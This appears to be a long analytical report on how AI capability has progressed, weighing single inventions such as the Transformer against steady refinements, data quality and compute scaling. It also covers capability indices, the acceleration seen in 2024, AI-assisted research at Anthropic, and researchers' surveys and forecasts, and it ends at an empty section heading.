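
The team calculated the figure of 3.7 rather than measuring it in an experiment. They used the original Chinchilla equation to work out how much compute the better balance would save. That equation contained the fitting errors described earlier. With the corrected constants, the calculation gives about 2.4, which hardly changes the overall picture.

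By these estimates, an LSTM would have needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The LSTM would have needed more than 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The Transformer therefore meets the definition of a breakthrough.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. The growth follows from the difference in exponents:

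1. With compute *C*, the old method has an excess loss of A × C^(−a).
2. With compute *K*, the new method has an excess loss of B × K^(−b).
3. The two are equal when K = constant × C^(a/b).
4. The gain is C/K, which equals constant × C^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents are the same, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is constant. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain grows with compute. For example, if *a* is 0.075 and *b* is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times more compute raises it tenfold.

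Suppose that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If this is the old method's compute, the gain rises by 4.1^0.25, or about 1.4-fold a year, although nobody has invented anything new. But companies were in fact scaling up the new method. In terms of its compute, *K*, the exponent is b/a − 1, which makes the apparent improvement 1.6-fold a year.

The choice of comparison can create or remove a trend in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models seems to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not rise when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

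In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that most of the steady improvement in the 22,000-fold estimate arose in this way, from "milking ever more advantage" from a single switch. A commenter on the essay objected that the data behind the estimate include models with similar compute released at different times, which should in principle show whether methods were still improving. But the commenter conceded that compute and release date rise together so closely that the statistics can barely separate them.

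### Doubts about the size of the gap

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP. Applying their results to the training compute of leading models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude, and the difference in slopes might change over that range.

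Small errors in the slopes have a large effect over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the better balance between model size and training text accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that these two changes dominate is much firmer than the figure of 352.

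The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. The team tuned the learning rate for each design across many sizes and confirmed that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. But it took most other settings from a 2017 paper, and acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Poor settings for small models tilted the curve in OpenAI's early scaling law, for example. Researchers have since spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

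The experiments probably also favoured the LSTMs by limiting the models to 128 tokens at a time. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, which used 1,024 tokens, LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. With longer inputs, the Transformer's lead would probably have been larger.

Research on speech recognition supports the direction of the result. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), by Droppo and Elibol, gives exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Transformers improved faster as models grew. By the formula above, 10,000 times more compute would raise the Transformer's gain about fourfold with the speech exponents, compared with about 13-fold with the text exponents.

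Sanderson and colleagues used the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer matched older systems that used 23 times as much compute, and the larger one matched a group of networks that used 52 times as much. These figures need no extrapolation, although some of the older systems were not LSTMs.

The gap is also specific to the old LSTM. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The xLSTM models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute, from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and they used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which xLSTM has an advantage because it needs less compute to handle earlier text. They compared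 xLSTM only with ordinary Transformers, not with the mixture-of-experts designs in many leading models.

This supports Branwen's suspicion that recurrent networks could have worked, but it does not show that enlarging the LSTMs of 2017 would have been enough, because xLSTM is a new design. Its layers can process a training passage in parallel, as a Transformer's can, and they alternate with the same kind of simple layer that Transformers use.

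### Better text against better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so they could not measure the effect of improving it. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this effect is the largest. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that tested this claim directly.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest collection consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, much like GPT-2's training text. The latest drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a program trained to recognise text that improves a model.

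The researchers trained models using combinations of recipes and collections, with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size each time. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing loss would have been unfair, because a model more easily predicts text that resembles its training text. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

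At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text improved efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the gain of about 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

The result depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the Reddit-based text from 2019. This is unsurprising because the tests used easy questions in ordinary English, and a programming test could have reversed the order. The recipes also had little tuning apart from the learning rate, so the gain of 3.7 is less certain than the reported margins of error suggest.

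Better text may also matter less in large models. A small model has little spare capacity, so poor text harms its performance a lot, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering improved results at low compute but worsened them at high enough compute. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed set of pages.

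The researchers warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think it helped mainly by making larger runs possible, not by saving compute. As networks, passages and groups of chips grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and chips can sit idle waiting for data. Much model research removes these obstacles. A comparison between small models does not measure the value of that work, because small models rarely run into such problems.

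| | Gundlach and colleagues | Experiment on recipes and text |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure | Loss on one kind of web text | Scores on ten easy tests |
| Compute | Up to about 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 | 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP |
| Training text | The same throughout | One new collection for each year |
| Largest gain | 352, from LSTM to Transformer | 12.0, from better text |

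The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the later experiment starts after the largest change in the earlier one. The later experiment also used the best balance of model size and training text for every recipe, which removes the second-largest change. The remaining improvement in models is 2.6-fold in one study and 3.7-fold in the other. Both results suggest that refining the Transformer brought modest gains, at least in small models.

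### Many small steps on one task

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, examined all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. The average record made training only about 4.6% faster, but together the records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

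METR rated each idea by how hard it would have been to find. Those rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newer software library, produced about a 21-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from earlier papers or software contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of earlier work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. An analyst made these ratings with help from an AI model, so the boundaries between categories are rough.

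This is the clearest experimental case of large progress through small steps, but part of the progress was catching up, because early contestants mostly added techniques researchers already knew. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT study, estimates the gain on this kind of task at only about 1.6-fold a year when the text and model size stay the same.

The contest also rewards tricks that suit one small model. Its best-known invention, the learning algorithm Muon, later helped train large models such as Kimi K2. But in tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon was among the algorithms whose lead over AdamW shrank as models grew.

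Byrnes gives a similar account of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a drop of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this drop could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from better text. This breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models, but it is compatible with the experiments.

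### Why both sides can claim the result

People who credit breakthroughs can point out that one invention supplied 72% of the logarithmic gain from better methods up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of design, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new designs. Byrnes takes a similar view of the past, in which the Transformer was a major advance but further improvements to the core learning method have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

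A commenter on the essay listed 15 techniques from recent models that the MIT team had not tested. A team member replied that these techniques fall outside the period they studied. The low figure for refinements is therefore weak evidence about progress after 2023.

Supporters of scaling can also cite the Transformer, because most of its value appeared only as compute grew. MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the experiments, says that apparent progress in algorithms may be "driven by compute scaling rather than many incremental innovations". Forethought cites figures from the first version of the group's paper, in which better methods brought a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have brought only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought also cites studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in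 one and 20-fold in another, so the Transformer may not be the only recent invention whose value increases with scale.

The published curves also allow a comparison in terms of loss, which gives scaling more of the credit:

| Network | Loss at 10^16 FLOP | Loss at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.26 | 3.21 |
| Modern Transformer | 4.70 | 2.66 |

Raising compute from the smaller budget to the larger one lowers the loss by about 2.05 for either network, while replacing the LSTM with the Transformer lowers it by about 0.55 at either budget. More compute therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the total fall, whichever change comes first. But a larger LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute to match the Transformer at the smaller budget, and more than 3,000 times as much at the larger one, because the loss falls more slowly as compute grows. The values at the larger budget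 are extrapolations, so the doubts described above apply to them.

This division wrongly treats the two causes as independent. The Transformer probably caused some of the scaling that made it so valuable. LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips, so training one with 10^22 FLOP might have taken impractically long. Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers an LSTM's excess loss by about 14%, compared with 19% for a modern Transformer, so investors would have had less reason to pay for larger runs.

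Scaling may also make inventions easier to find. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method stands out more as experiments grow, even if researchers implement it badly. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM by so much that somebody would probably have noticed.

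## Frontier capability over time: steady trend, jumps and changes of pace

The scores of leading models can help show whether overall capability has risen steadily or in leaps. Unlike controlled experiments, which use small models and published methods, these scores also reflect the methods that companies keep secret, applied at full scale. No single test covers the whole period, because GPT-3 would have scored almost nothing on a test that is hard for the models of 2026, and every leading model now gets close to full marks on one that suited GPT-3. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one scale.

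### How the two main scales work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a critique of such measures, gives the equation behind it:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

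A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them have scores on both older and newer benchmarks, and those scores link the two.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a rating of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a rating of 150 does not mean a model is 20% better than one rated 125. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a rating. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' ratings. Old ratings also shift slightly whenever new results arrive.

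METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. The original collection had 170 tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Of these, 66 take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take experts at least eight hours. METR records which tasks a model completes and fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as:

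probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The estimates are rough, with a usual error of about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's (2026) note on the measure's limits. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Transformer reports that about a third of the tasks in the main collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks because models were outgrowing the old one. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)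 were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure.

### Why neither scale has natural units

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. In the ECI, the distances between models come from the assumed S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently.

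Plotted over time, the ECI looks like a fairly straight line, while time horizons in minutes curve steeply upwards. Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would make the time horizon grow about sevenfold a year. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is five points on the ECI, but Lewis notes that it would be larger than all earlier progress combined if every extra minute of time horizon counted equally.

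The size of a single jump in capability means little without a comparison on the same scale. A change of pace is somewhat more informative, especially if it appears on scales that researchers built in different ways.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a change on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

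The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The rest allowed a bend at some date or continuous acceleration, up to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers tested each one on later models:

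1. They fitted the curve to early models only. For the ECI, these were models released up to June 2024.
2. They measured how far its predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months.
3. They added the next model to the data, fitted the curve again and repeated the test.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves with continuous acceleration did almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the trend.

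WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, too little to rule out a change of pace.

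### A bend in April or a jump in September

Epoch AI has published two other estimates of the acceleration in the ECI, which give different dates and rates.

| | Earlier estimate | September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| First models included | December 2021 | March 2023, starting with GPT-4 |
| Shape | One continuous line with a bend | Two separate lines |
| Date of the change | April 8, 2024 | September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared |
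| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 14 |

Epoch AI's earlier analysis let a program choose the date of the bend but required the two parts of the line to meet there. Such a line cannot jump, so if scores really jumped in September 2024, the best-fitting line would start climbing earlier. Epoch AI's September update allows a jump. In mid-September 2024, its line for reasoning models is at about 137.3 and its line for other models is at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Extended backwards, the two lines would meet in early February 2024, though no reasoning model existed then. Most of the disagreement over the date could therefore come from whether the line is allowed to jump.

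The rates before the change differ partly because the analyses start at different points. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models of its time, and in the earlier data it scored about seven points more than GPT-3.5, from a year before. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 leaves out that jump but includes the slow year that followed, which makes the later acceleration look larger.

Individual scores also give reason to doubt that reasoning training caused all of the acceleration. The best score among models without reasoning training rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by ten points in less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a pace of about 11 points a year. Progress in these models had evidently sped up too, perhaps because of better training text or because rivals had caught up with GPT-4. Epoch AI also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning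 model, so the steeper line includes the effects of larger training runs and all the other changes companies made after that date.

Lewis suggests that the acceleration could be partly an artefact of benchmark design. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and both the ECI and the time horizon depend on such benchmarks. If those introduced in 2024 made the same gain in capability look larger, both measures would show a faster rise, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation. The equation behind the ECI should correct for differences between benchmarks, but only if the same S-shaped curve fits all of them.

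A trend can therefore date a change of pace to within several months at best, but the cause has to be inferred from what else happened then. The timing is good evidence that reasoning training contributed because direct experiments such as R1-Zero had already shown that it had a large effect. The trend alone would fit several explanations.

### Leaps between GPT generations

GPT-5 disappointed many people who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI compared that leap with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for this comparison because nearly all the tests on which GPT-3 scored above zero were too easy by the time of GPT-5. The time horizon measured by METR grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

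The horizon grew less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it also had less time to grow. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The average pace was almost the same, with the horizon doubling about every 6.5 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. Within the second period, though, growth was slow at first and fast at the end.

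They also don't show the intermediate steps. The table combines time horizons from the earlier Epoch AI analysis with index scores from the September update.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Not rated | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
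| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |

If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users would have seen a 24-point gain all at once. Because it released many models in between, GPT-5 was only 2.5 points above the best of them, o3-pro, and its time horizon was 1.5 times that of o3. The largest step in the table after GPT-4 is to o1-preview, whose time horizon was more than three times that of GPT-4 Turbo.

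Competition has had the same effect across companies. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models typically held it for about seven weeks.

If the best achievable score rises by 14 points a year, a field that releases one model a year will show annual jumps of 14 points. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, each step will be about 1.9 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. Progress is equally fast in both cases, but people who follow individual releases would call the first a series of breakthroughs and the second incremental. In one version of the April analysis, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive record scores so that more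 frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress.

### Late 2026 as a test of the trend

The September update used data up to September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the models released that autumn test the update's trend line. The table compares the extended line with the scores in Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11.

| Model | Release | Trend | 90% range for the next record model | Actual score |
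|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 165 | 162 to 171 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 168 | 164 to 174 | 174 |

GPT-6 Astra was above the trend line but within the range. It scored 6.5 points more than the best model in the September data, about the same as the first reasoning model's lead over its predecessors in 2024. A gain of that size equals about a year of progress at the old rate and five to six months at the new rate.

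Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend line, at the top of the range and equivalent to roughly five months of extra progress. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A fluke in one model's results is a less likely explanation now that two companies have reached that level, although both models took many of the same tests. The scores may also come from a slightly different version of the index than the line does. Neither score is close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard of ten years of progress at once, which would be 140 points at the current rate.

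GPT-6 Astra's results on another index, the main one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at first gave a very different impression. An early summary from the firm, carried in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described its performance as "similar" to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which agrees with the gain of 0.3 points in the results at launch. By September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 53, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1.

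The firm's results on individual tests help explain how an average can change so much. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench, where models work through a computer's command line, against 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, perhaps because it took 24 turns per task where Sol took 45. An index with more weight on command-line work would show a leap, while one with more weight on the professional tasks could show a decline. The later scores come from version 4.3 of the index, which combines ten tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol*.

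### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The pace may have changed again in late 2025. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

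The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had thus made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, though Infobae notes that this share is very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes are additive, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

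Including METR's scores for models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a lasting increase in pace a better explanation than a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone judging only by released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Outsiders who rely on public models can therefore miss a lasting increase in pace for months.

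They also cannot check most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a road map. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

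METR says the true acceleration could be smaller for two reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

### Whether automated trial and error speeds up small improvements

Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and even if they were accurate, they would describe the speed of individuals rather than of the company. If half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, writing the code 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

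Other estimates show a similar gap between individual tasks and overall progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that each researcher's output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' labour fourfold would speed up AI progress only 1.75-fold.

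Incremental research should benefit most from this kind of help. Much of it is making a small change, training a model and checking the score, and AI systems can do each of these steps when someone specifies the task clearly. In the earlier example, a laboratory that made ten improvements in a year, each of 12%, gained about 3.1-fold. If automation let it find twenty, the gain would be about 9.6-fold, and the trend would become twice as steep on a logarithmic scale without any breakthrough.

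That is an upper limit, because small gains often overlap and reliable tests need a lot of compute. A laboratory that runs twice as many experiments will therefore probably make less than twice as much progress, unless AI also improves its choice of experiments.

It is less clear whether more trial and error would produce another invention like the Transformer. It would if Branwen is right that researchers find such designs largely by trying many variations. So far, Anthropic's staff have mostly used AI as an assistant, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because it had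 changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

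## What researchers have judged, and how their forecasts have fared

In the best-known survey on the subject, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran the survey for a panel of 24 experienced researchers.

The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% did research for companies, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. Few respondents could have seen the leading companies' unpublished results.

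"Current AI approaches" could mean pre-training alone or everything researchers were then using, including reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced while the panel was at work. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the phrase to language models. Also, someone who thinks one more invention would be enough would give the same answer as someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken. The result therefore counts against the strong form of the case for iteration but is compatible with the weak form, which allows for occasional large inventions.

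In answer to another question, 62% of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This suggests that some of them thought symbolic methods were what was missing. That estimate now looks too high for mathematics, where most of the improvement has come from training language models to reason.

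### Newer surveys

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, nine times as many as the AAAI survey had. They collected the answers in June and July 2024, before the first reasoning model was released. They asked about worries rather than forecasts because, they argued, surveys that treat researchers as forecasters hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

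The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The median date, if it did arrive, was 2050. Such a late date suggests that the experts expected serious obstacles, but it doesn't show whether those were missing ideas, limited compute or slow commercial development.

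*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes further weaknesses in any survey of this kind: optimists about the field may be more likely to take part, rewording a question can change the answers substantially, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

### The case for new ideas

In November 2024, Sutskever said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A year later, he told Patel that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025, so he evidently uses these periods loosely. His claim that models learn less efficiently than people is easier to test.

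Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text is too poor a source of knowledge about the physical world. He expects human-level AI to need systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. The AAAI panel's chapter on robotics makes the related argument that writers leave out everyday knowledge they assume readers share, and that watching video passively does not teach a system how to act.

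In their 2024 essay "AI scaling myths", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities, and they saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI. Developers have never properly tested the second claim, because they added reasoning training within months and have since scaled up both pretraining and reasoning training.

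### The case for iteration

In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. He said he still held his 2017 hypothesis, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, summarises what Amodei thinks matters: compute, the quantity, quality and variety of data, the length of training, a training objective that scales, and two technical conditions that keep training stable.

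Because reinforcement learning can count as a training objective that scales, Amodei can treat reasoning training as confirming his hypothesis, while someone who takes "scaling" to mean a larger pre-training run would call it a new method. He also says little in his list about how hard it is to find an objective that scales, and finding one might require an invention.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in an open letter, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, that progress became more laborious once companies had used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model's knowledge of a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate text about it, remove duplicates and poor material, and paraphrase the rest. Teaching a model to use a web browser can be even more laborious because it requires simulated environments.

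Ng agrees with Sutskever that people generalise much more widely than models do, and from much less experience. He accepts that future breakthroughs could make the work less piecemeal. But he expects rapid progress even without them, because models carry over some of what they learn to tasks outside their training. He rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI within a few years.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, gives more of the credit to an invention, the Transformer. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written discussion with the investor Michael Burry and others, Clark recalls that in 2017 most people were betting on training agents from scratch on increasingly hard tasks. In his account, that approach failed to produce general systems, and pre-training on large datasets overtook it because the Transformer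 made pre-training much more efficient and scaling laws let developers predict what a larger run would bring. Developers have since returned to training agents, which has become useful now that they start from a pre-trained model.

### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. According to the summary of these reports in "Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains", OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees blamed a shortage of good new text, and said that synthetic text had made Orion too similar to earlier models. Altman replied that "there is no wall". Amodei also saw no sign of progress levelling off, but said it could at any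 time.

The detail about Orion is weaker evidence than it looks. Going from a quarter of a training run to the whole run only quadruples the compute, so a modest further gain would be expected even if the scaling law held. The result would be more worrying if the first quarter had used far more compute than GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the compute used for either.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and its reception matched the employees' disappointment. The companies also shifted their effort to other kinds of training, as the reports had said they would. But overall progress did not slow. DeepLearning.AI was close to right when it commented at the time that the curves for pre-training might be flattening but progress as a whole was not.

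The question came up again in August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, when the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" He considered it plausible that AI tools would improve only gradually over the next few years. Fifteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points more than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gain was about as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which had taken roughly twice as long.

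The recovery vindicated both scaling and new training methods. Reasoning training came first, two months before the Orion reports, and larger runs such as GPT-6 Astra's followed. People who had said that larger pre-training runs were becoming a poor investment were right for a time, but any who concluded that AI would stall, or that larger runs would never be worthwhile again, were wrong.

### Who forecast the pace well

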